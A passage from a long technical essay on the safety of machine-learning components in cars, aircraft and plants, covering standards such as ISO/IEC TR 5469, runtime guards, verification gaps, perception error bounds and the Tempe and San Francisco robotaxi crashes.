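1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to neural networks in the cloud.
2. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect temperature and energy use.
3. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, along with any that break a list of limits set by the operators.
4. It sends the most efficient remaining actions to the data centre.
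5. The local control system checks them against its own limits and carries them out.

If the AI breaks a limit, the equipment automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and the ordinary on-site rules then take over without a sudden change to the equipment.

These protections aren't equally strong. The confidence estimate comes from the learned system, which can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. The local limits and the on-site rules don't depend on the network, so only they can support a safety claim. Gamble and Gao don't assign the system a SIL or describe separate protective sensors, and the obvious danger is to servers more than to people. The example therefore illustrates the division of work but not the strictest form of independence.

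At launch, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the data centres had used before. Nine months later the saving was about 30%, and the training data had grown from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Other changes may have contributed, because the comparison is with past performance rather than with a similar site still under the old rules. The saving applies only to cooling, not to all the electricity a data centre uses.

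Some of the gain came from methods the operators hadn't thought of. In winter, for example, the system learned to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. But Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, which meant saving less energy. The traditional position requires giving up some performance in this way, though the loss is modest in a cooling plant.

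### New standards let learning in

The first major step away from the traditional position was ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts uses of AI by how close they come to the safety function:

| Level | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the running safety system, and able to make decisions automatically |
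| A2 | Part of the running safety system, but unable to make decisions, as in some diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, for a function that can't |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it can't affect it |

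It then sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for class I. For class II, they cover part of the work, and developers can fill the gap with extra methods. For class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough.

Class I is acceptable at every level, class II needs extra requirements at levels A1 to C, and class III is acceptable only at level D. A system may keep learning in operation only at level D. A controller that changes how often the protection has to act, like the one in the chemical plant above, is at level C. Under this scheme, even an optimiser outside the safety function needs some scrutiny unless engineers can separate it completely.

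The evidence for class II includes tests on enough data to support the target failure rate, and monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data. But TR 5469 puts more weight on the design of the whole system than on improving the network. Its design options include a guard and a fallback controller without AI.

The report contains guidance rather than requirements, but *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) warns that courts may still treat it as a statement of good practice. Ladkin also argues that the report's picture of AI, in which an algorithm consults a model and outputs something like a prediction, doesn't fit adaptive flight control. On a modified F-15 that NASA flew in the 2000s, for example, a neural network helped to produce the commands that moved the control surfaces.

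A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn the guidance into requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, non-AI protection around an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

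IEC 61508 is also being revised. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC (2026) project record, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). A draft scope from BSI, the British standards body, covers class I software, and class II software in combination with TS 22440, but excludes class III. If the final text keeps this wording, the standard will go from discouraging AI above SIL 1 to allowing it wherever developers can supply the missing evidence.

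Carmakers already have a more detailed guide in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), which allows machine learning in vehicle functions that affect safety. Under the August 2024 draft, developers have to provide a structured argument much like a safety case. They have to derive safety requirements for the learned component, analyse the training data for gaps, test the component and the whole system, and keep checking the argument once cars are on the road. They also need reasons to trust the software they used for training. In February 2026, ISO listed proposals for a two-part version, with definitions in one part and general requirements in the other (ISO, 2026).

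Aviation is moving more cautiously. In November 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, opened a consultation on general rules for trustworthy AI (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). The proposal would allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the rules to each field of aviation.

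EASA grades AI from Level 0, where it gathers information with no link to decisions, to Level 3, where it operates with little or no human intervention. Under the 2025 proposal, developers would have to classify their system, define the conditions in which it operates, assess its risks and design it around the people who use it. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports its view that black-box systems are unsuitable when nobody can understand or track their decisions.

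A separate standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is meant to tell aircraft manufacturers how to engineer systems and equipment that use machine learning. In 2021 a joint committee of the two standards bodies published an analysis of why existing aviation standards can't be relied on for AI, and the new standard is its replacement for learned components. The committee put a draft out for comment in August 2025 and aimed to publish in June 2026. It is a process standard, so its evidence is largely records of how developers built and checked the system. The work programme on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page schedules a study of gaps concerning reinforcement learning for mid-2027, which suggests that clear rules for controllers trained by trial and error will take longer.

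Railways have stayed closest to the traditional view. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the railway software standard that would acknowledge AI in areas that aren't critical to safety and give guidance on its use in support tools.

### When safety depends on recognition

A pressure limit is easy to state, and a sensor can measure the pressure. Avoiding people is harder for a driverless car because no sensor measures whether something is a person. TR 5469 gives detecting all pedestrians as an example of a requirement that is hard to write down, because it has to cover cases such as a person in a wheelchair. Trained networks are far better than hand-written programs at recognising people in camera images and at finding a runway in an aerial image.

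Critics of the traditional position conclude that keeping learned components out of the safety function would make some systems less safe or impossible to build. Ladkin observes that developers already use learned vision in road vehicles because of what it can do, even though the techniques in IEC 61508 can't handle it. This objection is convincing for driverless cars on ordinary streets.

Defenders can reply that many safety functions work without recognizing objects. A light curtain in a factory stops a press when anything interrupts its beams, whether a hand or a cardboard box, and a needless stop there does little harm. On the road, a radar measures an object's distance and closing speed without identifying it, and simple rules can use these measurements to brake. Ladkin recounts that the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had Volvo's own automatic braking system, but Uber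 had disabled it.

Radar alone isn't enough for automatic braking. Metal signs and drain covers return strong echoes, while people return weak ones, so a car that braked hard for every echo would endanger the traffic behind it. Designers therefore restrict automatic braking to the clearer cases.

Lüth's formula can be used to estimate how much such partial cover might reduce misses. Suppose a camera network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a radar misses one in ten. If their failures were independent, both would miss only one in 10,000. But a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both until it is too late. If that happens once in 2,000 cases, the rate at which both miss is 0.0005 + 0.0001, or six in 10,000. The radar then removes 40% of the network's misses instead of 90%, and the safety of the car still depends mainly on the network.

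Aircraft have a better substitute at many airports, where radio beams from an instrument landing system guide them to the runway without image recognition. Without the beams, a pilot or a camera still has to find the runway, and the beams can't show whether another aircraft is on it.

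## Does the proof describe the system that runs?

Suppose the car from the Simplex example is travelling at 20 m/s and is now 55 m from the obstacle. The guard lets it accelerate for half a second and then orders full braking, with the car 44.75 m away at 21 m/s. Dry brakes, which slow the car by 5 m/s², can just stop it in that distance. If the brakes are wet and slow it by only 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s (33 km/h). No component broke a rule and the proof contains no mistake, but the proof assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s².

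A network with a proof and no guard could crash the car in the same way, because its proof uses the same model of the brakes. Both kinds of proof protect the car only if the model matches the software and the physical world.

Engineers can allow for wet brakes by assuming weaker braking. In their highway study, Prebet and colleagues proved their rules with symbols instead of numbers, so an engineer can change the assumed braking without a new proof. For our car, a guard set for braking of 4 m/s² allows acceleration only at 65.4 m or more. Choosing which number to assume is harder. On ice that limits braking to 1 m/s², the car would need about 231 m, and a guard always set for ice would make the car useless in traffic.

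### A "brake" action that sped the car up

The highway study shows how easily a model can differ from the running system, even when the system's environment is itself a program. The organisers of ABZ'25, a conference on formal methods, supplied a written specification, a driving simulator called highway-env and some trained networks. The task was to prevent a car on a single straight lane from hitting neighbouring cars.

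At each control step, the network scores three actions (braking, holding speed and accelerating), and the car takes the one with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues wrote a model from the specification and proved in KeYmaera X that a car whose controller stays within their envelope never collides. In the model, the other car can brake or accelerate at any moment, as hard as its limits allow, and the controlled car's reaction time and braking force can vary within bounds. ModelPlex then turned the envelope into a condition on the three scores, which was used both for guards and for a VerSAILLE proof about the network.

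The condition assumes that the software between the network and the wheels works, so that the car slows down whenever "brake" has the highest score. In the supplied configuration, it sometimes didn't. Each "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a second controller moved the car's speed towards the target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s.

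KeYmaera X could not have found this fault, because its proof concerned the written specification. The researchers found it by manually examining the supplied networks. They then switched the simulator to an option in which "brake" always brakes, and trained a new network. But that option requires a minimum and a maximum acceleration, and if a programmer enters a list of actions instead, the simulator uses the first two as the limits, so a list of −5, 0 and 5 m/s² would produce a car that can't accelerate.

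The verifier ran for 3.6 hours on the new network and returned nearly 15,000 counterexample regions. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes when the car ahead drove normally and 3,593 when it made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes in normal traffic.

The researchers then ran the 1,000 trials mentioned in the first section, in which the network crashed 996 times while following a braking car, always from a state where it could have avoided the crash. They tried two guards, one that replaced an unsafe action with a fallback and one that chose the highest-scoring safe action. Both prevented every crash, and the guards also raised the average reward in these trials from 5.44 to 16.47.

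Prebet and colleagues trace the network's failure to its training. The simulator moved other cars using a formula devised to study traffic congestion, and cars that follow it rarely brake hard. The simulator also always gave the controlled car full braking power, although the specification allows for less, and it seems to have started its runs from a small part of the possible states.

### No crashes in 1,000 runs

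The researchers trained a second network in more dangerous conditions. At every control step, a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of the runs began in states from which the controlled car could avoid a crash. They also gave the network only two layers of 16 units to make it easier to verify, and they fixed the braking deceleration at 5 m/s².

This network drove 1,000 runs behind braking cars without a crash. The formula from the section on testing then gives 95% confidence that it crashes in fewer than 0.3% of such runs. But the verifier found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from examples in these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

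These results are compatible because the 1,000 runs sampled situations the simulator usually generates, while the verifier picked out situations the network handles badly. The crash counts therefore don't estimate how often the network would crash in use. They show that the network isn't guaranteed to be safe, and that 1,000 clean runs were too few, or too alike, to reveal this.

Some of the crashes happened even though the controlled car made an emergency stop from a state where the proof shows that braking is enough to avoid a crash. There were 181 such cases in normal traffic and 40 behind a braking car. They occurred because the simulator advances in small time steps and treats the car's speed as constant within each one, whereas a real car's speed changes continuously.

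A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² should stop in exactly 40 m. If a simulator takes ten steps per second and moves the car during each step at the speed it had at the start of that step, the car travels 41 m. With 100 steps per second, it travels 40.1 m. A car that should stop half a metre short of an obstacle therefore hits it in the coarse simulation but not in the fine one. When the researchers used finer steps, the crashes during emergency stops disappeared, but almost all of the crashes that the network had caused remained.

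### Relaxing the check on the environment

In early experiments, the simulator departed from the model so often that the second check would have switched the guard off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the check so that it tested only whether the current state satisfied the invariant, which roughly means that the car still had room to stop, and no longer compared each movement with the model. They had to loosen this test too, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the maximum.

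The relaxed check can detect that the car is too close to the one in front, but while there still appears to be room, it can't tell whether the brakes are weaker than the model assumes. The guards' record of no crashes in 1,000 trials is therefore good test evidence, but it doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because the simulator did not always meet the theorem's assumptions.

Prebet and colleagues treated the model as right and the simulator as wrong throughout, and the written specification supports them. They acknowledge that the model is sometimes at fault, and that many projects have no document that could show which of the two is wrong. They conclude that highway-env provides no reliable basis for training safe car controllers.

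### Bugs next to verified code

The faulty "brake" action was in ordinary code beside the part that the proof covered. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports many bugs in similar places in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These three research systems keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. Each proof relies on a "shim layer" of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

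| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi truncated its old saved data before the new copy was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program was verified |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once |
| Protocols | 0 | |

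Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the surrounding system. Verdi's server, for example, relied on one read from a network connection returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived.

One crash occurred in code that a tool had generated from the verified part of Verdi. When a server fell behind, the leading server ran a function that listed the missed records, calling itself once for each one. If the other server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the nested calls used up the available memory and crashed the leading server. The function was logically correct, but Verdi's proof did not cover its memory use.

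IronFleet carried out each request only once, although its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove the feature, and the verifier still accepted the program. In a payment system, such a change could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they set out to prove.

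The most encouraging result in the table is that Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that keep the servers' copies consistent, despite searching for more than eight months. These protocols are notoriously difficult to program, and mature systems without proofs have many bugs in them. The study covers only three prototypes, but it suggests that the proofs eliminated the errors they covered. The remaining bugs were mostly in a few hundred lines of connecting code, where engineers can concentrate their tests. The researchers' own test kit, which duplicates network packets and interrupts disk writes, among other things, detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

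Commercial software has had the same problem. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a bug that made libcrux, a set of verified cryptographic libraries, produce wrong outputs. The bug was in an internal component that gives the libraries access to special processor instructions. Symbolic Software, a harsh critic of the developers, argues that users don't care which layer a bug is in. A week later, Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, published *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), which accepts the need to document exactly what the proofs cover and assume. Better documentation wouldn't have prevented the wrong outputs, but it could have shown users which parts still needed tests.

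### Rounding errors in networks

A proof about a network can also fail because of arithmetic. Many verifiers treat the network's numbers as exact, but a computer stores each one with a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,005 to 100,000,008.

Suppose a network for the toy car, which must keep p + 0.5v above zero, computes its velocity as

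v = −1.5 × (relu(p + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000)

In exact arithmetic, the two large numbers cancel and v = −1.5p. The car's position half a second later, p + 0.5v, is then 0.25p, which is positive whenever p is, so a verifier that uses exact numbers approves the network. On a 32-bit computer at 5 m, rounding makes the bracket 8 instead of 5. The network outputs −12 m/s instead of −7.5 m/s, and half a second later the car is a metre past the wall.

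The order of the operations matters too. If the computer subtracted the two large numbers first and then added 5, it would get the right answer. The same weights can therefore give different outputs on two machines that add in different orders.

These weights are contrived, but the problem also occurs in existing networks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents an efficient way to search for inputs on which a verifier's conclusion that a network is robust is false. A network is robust if small changes to an input don't change its answer. Jia and Rinard also constructed networks that make another kind of verifier give wrong results. This is a particular concern for a buyer who gets a network from an untrusted supplier with a claim that it passed verification.

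They propose that verifiers either model rounding accurately or allow for the worst-case rounding error. VeriPhy takes the second approach for a guard. For a neural network, the verifier has to carry the bounds on each number through every layer, which loosens the bounds and makes the proof harder.

### What cheaper proofs change

Developers have usually left connecting code unverified because proofs took years of expert work. AI has greatly reduced that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

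The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of generated data to see if it crashes. Claude turned each test into a theorem about all inputs up to 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

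EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and use a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A decompression library could do all this and still return the wrong file. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover programs that run several threads at once, code linked in when the program starts, or faulty hardware.

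Other projects are relaxing some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux process on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Google system's agents went beyond the absence of crashes and proved security properties of the unmodified machine code of the Signal messaging protocol, including that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.

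Engineers who prove properties of machine code don't have to trust the compiler or write a separate model for every programming language, as Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. They still have to trust the models of the processor and the operating system. For Signal, 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, so people have to review about one line for every 250 that the checker handles.

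Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI model invents nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it. But a checker can't reject a valid proof about the wrong model of the system or the wrong specification, and AI can now produce such proofs with little effort too.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd implements Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code. The paper also reports that such formal models, when written by leading AI systems, scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

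The wrong specification can be harder to spot. In another test, an AI system had to formalise the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The system defined x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part is never true and the false statement becomes provable. An envelope that permits no action passes its proof for the same reason, because no action ever meets the proof's "if" condition.

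People write faulty specifications too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for verified programs, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. A program proved correct against one of those 80 specifications might meet the wrong requirement.

Tests can still find bugs in parts of a system that the proofs don't cover. Ten AI agents built and proved lean-zip, a compression program that kirancodes.me describes as a landmark result. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of 105 million test runs, which found no memory errors in the application code. They did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run.

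For a car, proofs that take less work to write could cover much of the kinds of code where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs: the software that turns "brake" into brake pressure, the code that schedules the controller, and the guard. Proving the braking software correct would have exposed the fault in the highway simulator, provided that the specification required "brake" to slow the car. AI-written proofs can't establish that wet brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², and a network verifier would still have to perform a large search. More of the remaining risk would lie in the physical assumptions and the specification.

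Engineers can test a model against the real system, as the Anthropic project did. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter followed a formal model of how the standard one behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. A carmaker could similarly compare its model with recorded drives, but the records would contain few emergency stops on wet roads.

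### Which errors a monitor can detect

A monitor can detect a mismatch only through something it measures, and the warning helps only if a safe response is still available. Both conditions hold when a controller stalls, because a timer detects the missed deadline at once and a guard with a stored plan can keep braking.

Rounding errors in the network are also easy to handle, because a guard checks the number the network actually outputs. In the rounding example, the guard would receive −12 m/s from the network at 5 m, calculate 5 − 6 = −1 and reject the command. This is a good reason to keep a guard even on a network that has passed verification, as long as the guard allows for its own rounding.

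A "brake" action that speeds the car up is just as easy to detect, since the speed rises when it should fall. But a fallback controller that uses the same "brake" action would speed the car up even more. To benefit from the warning, the car needs a way to slow down that doesn't rely on the faulty code.

Wet brakes are harder because there is no evidence of the car's maximum braking until it brakes hard. In the example at the start of this section, full braking begins 44.75 m from the obstacle. Half a second later, the car is moving at 19 m/s instead of the 18.5 m/s the model predicts. An accurate speedometer would reveal the difference, but too late to prevent a collision, because the car is now 34.75 m from the obstacle and needs 45.1 m to stop.

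A more sensitive monitor might warn a fraction of a second sooner, but with more false alarms. If the speedometer can be off by 0.5 m/s, a difference of that size may only be measurement error. Testing the brakes hard at the start of each trip would give an earlier warning, but it wouldn't help if rain began on the way.

Some errors produce no warning. A monitor that enforces the written rules can't detect that a rule is missing, and it can also miss a constant sensor error. If a car's sensor always places an obstacle 5 m too far away, the measured distance shrinks as fast as the model predicts, so every reading looks normal until the car hits the obstacle.

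## Can a guard rely on learned perception?

The guard in the stopping-distance example needs the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. A speedometer supplies the speed, but a network may have to estimate the distance from a camera image. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the network's estimate is 55 m. The guard requires 54.35 m before it lets the car accelerate, so it allows half a second of acceleration and then orders full braking. If the estimate is 5% too high, the obstacle is really 52.4 m away, and the car hits it at 4.4 m/s (16 km/h).

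A larger margin fixes this, as it did for the toy car. If the estimate is never more than 5% too high, the guard can divide every reading by 1.05 before applying the rule. The safety proof then holds again, and the guard allows acceleration only at readings above 57.07 m, which is less than three metres above the original threshold.

No margin helps if the network misses the obstacle altogether, because the guard then has no distance to correct and allows acceleration as if the road were empty. Misclassifying an object can be just as dangerous. If the network locates a crossing cyclist perfectly but labels the cyclist as a car in the next lane, the predicted path will be wrong.

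### Why nobody can specify "pedestrian"

To prove that a network finds every pedestrian, a verifier would need a formula that is true of an image exactly when it contains a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and if one could be written in terms of pixel values, there would be no need to train a network. Without a definition of what counts as a pedestrian in an image, an assessor also has no requirement to trace, which is partly why industrial standards restrict learned perception.

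Verifiers can prove the narrower claim that slight changes to the pixels of one photograph don't alter the network's answer. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) object in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that limits on pixel noise don't capture many real-world effects. If a camera moves ten centimetres to the side, for example, many pixels change a lot, although one number describes the movement. Their method uses a mapping from the state of the system to the image, so a verifier can work with a range of positions instead of pixel values.

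*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) calls the lack of such a mapping a central challenge for aircraft that land by camera. A runway is an easier case than a pedestrian, whose appearance geometry can't predict. The runway is flat and has straight edges, so geometry predicts where those edges should appear in the image.

### Contracts on the size of the error

Researchers can't specify the image, so some specify the error instead. A **perception contract** is a statement such as "in dry daylight, the estimated distance is within 5% of the true distance". A proof shows that the whole system is safe with any perception that meets the contract, as our guard is when it divides the estimated distance by 1.05. Tests then check whether the actual network meets the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that this check depends on data, because the perception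 software and its relation to its surroundings are too complex to analyze without it. The safety theorem therefore rests on an assumption that is tested rather than proved, much like a braking proof that assumes dry roads.

The first contracts covered cars that keep to a straight lane, a system with three state variables. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends the method to an aircraft landing on a runway, with six variables, and a drone flying through gates, with twelve. The analysis finds the conditions under which each system is safe, and it can also find conditions that may make it unsafe, such as a low sun. Even without a complete proof, an airline could use that result to forbid camera-guided landings when the sun is low.

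*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes a limit on the perception error and checks whether the controller stays safe under the worst errors within that limit. Its method gives significantly tighter guarantees than tools that track whole sets of states, so it should reject fewer safe controllers.

A limit measured at one airport may be wrong at another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore combines a proof about a model of the system with a check that the model fits the place where the system will operate. The model gives a range for each probability instead of a single value, which leaves some room for differences between the two places.

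### An aircraft that steers by camera

The best-studied example is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along a centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (2020) describes the system. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A handwritten controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

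*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the steering rule:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the distance from the centreline in metres, θ is the heading error in degrees and φ is the steering angle in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 m from the line and heading 10 degrees away from it, the rule steers 8.1 degrees back. If the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is 5 m on the other side, so that p is −5, the rule steers only 0.7 degrees back. The aircraft then keeps moving away from the line because the rule, though sound, can't correct for a wrong input.

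To verify the whole loop, the researchers used a second network that generates runway images from the aircraft's position and heading. Together, the two networks map position and heading directly to a steering angle, and a verifier can analyse them as one network. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it may leave out an unusual shadow or a patch of snow. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead divides the aircraft's possible positions into classes and models the camera and network together as an estimator that sometimes picks the wrong class, so it doesn't need to generate images.

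Errors build on each other in the loop because one bad estimate moves the aircraft, which changes the next image. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) therefore searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would make the taxiing aircraft fail, instead of testing images one at a time.

*SAVER* (2024) reports a test with numbers. The aircraft starts 5 m from the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees, and random noise corrupts every pixel. After 100 m of taxiing, it should be within 1 m of the line with a probability of at least 90%. The number of simulated runs comes from a standard statistical inequality:

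n = ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability, and β is the chance that the error exceeds ε. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the formula gives 381 runs. The aircraft failed the test. The result applies to one starting position and one kind of noise, but that is enough to show that the 90% target doesn't hold in general.

### Statistical bounds on perception errors

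A contract needs a number for the largest error, and *conformal prediction* is a popular way to get one. Suppose engineers collect 999 images of obstacles at known distances and record how far the network overestimates each distance. They take the 990th smallest error, say 2.5 m, as the bound. If the next image comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking of all the errors, so the chance that it is no more than 2.5 m is at least 99%. The method works for any network because it uses only the network's errors.

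Our guard can now subtract 2.5 m from each reading, so it allows acceleration only at readings above 56.85 m. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield built on this principle and tried on an aircraft taxiing system. For each image, the perception network supplies a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield then restricts the aircraft's actions based on that set.

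A 99% guarantee for each reading becomes weaker over a whole approach. If the guard checks the distance twice a second, a ten-second approach involves 20 readings, and the chance that at least one error exceeds the bound could be as high as 20%. To reduce this to 1%, engineers would need a 99.95% guarantee for each reading. That takes at least 1,999 images and gives a larger bound, so the guard has to keep the car further back.

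*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) reduces unnecessary caution by letting the error bound vary with the state. If a camera's errors reach 4 m for distant obstacles but only 0.5 m for near ones, a single bound of 4 m would make the guard stop the car much too early. Separate bounds avoid this, and a verifier can use them to compute the reachable set.

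Missed objects are harder to deal with. Suppose the network fails to detect the obstacle in 5 of the 999 images, and the engineers count each miss as an infinite error. The 990th smallest error is still 2.5 m, so the 99% guarantee still holds, but the network misses about one obstacle in 200, and the guard does nothing about those. To cover all but one obstacle in a million, engineers would need about a million images, and the bound would be finite only if the network missed no obstacles in those images.

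*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies the method to obstacle regions instead of distances. It calibrates the regions that the perception system detects so that they allow for sensor and prediction errors, then passes them to a safety controller. It also considers a stricter guarantee, which allows for the chance that the calibration images were unrepresentative. Neither guarantee covers a change in conditions, so the 99% figure doesn't apply in fog if the engineers collected their images in summer.

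### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s), the same speed as the car in our example. The official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how Uber's software labelled the woman and predicted her path.

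| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
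| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, delays braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm, plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, but one of the software's rules kept it from predicting that she would cross. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path, so it treated the woman as a new object each time it relabeled her. Uber's design also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

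Another rule delayed the brakes in an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking at more than 7 m/s² or for braking force that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. If braking within those limits still couldn't prevent a crash after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could.

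Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 40 m from the woman two seconds before impact. Braking at 5 m/s² from there would have been just enough to stop it. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m away and 1.2 seconds from impact, but increasing the braking to 7 m/s² at the permitted rate of 5 m/s³ would have taken 1.4 seconds. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

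The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this crash, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different situation.

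### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), by Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combines Exponent's timelines with those of a legal investigation.

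| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −2.0 | Cruise's software starts to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 m in front of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The software detects something in the lane and commands the car to brake, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, but the software registers a side impact |
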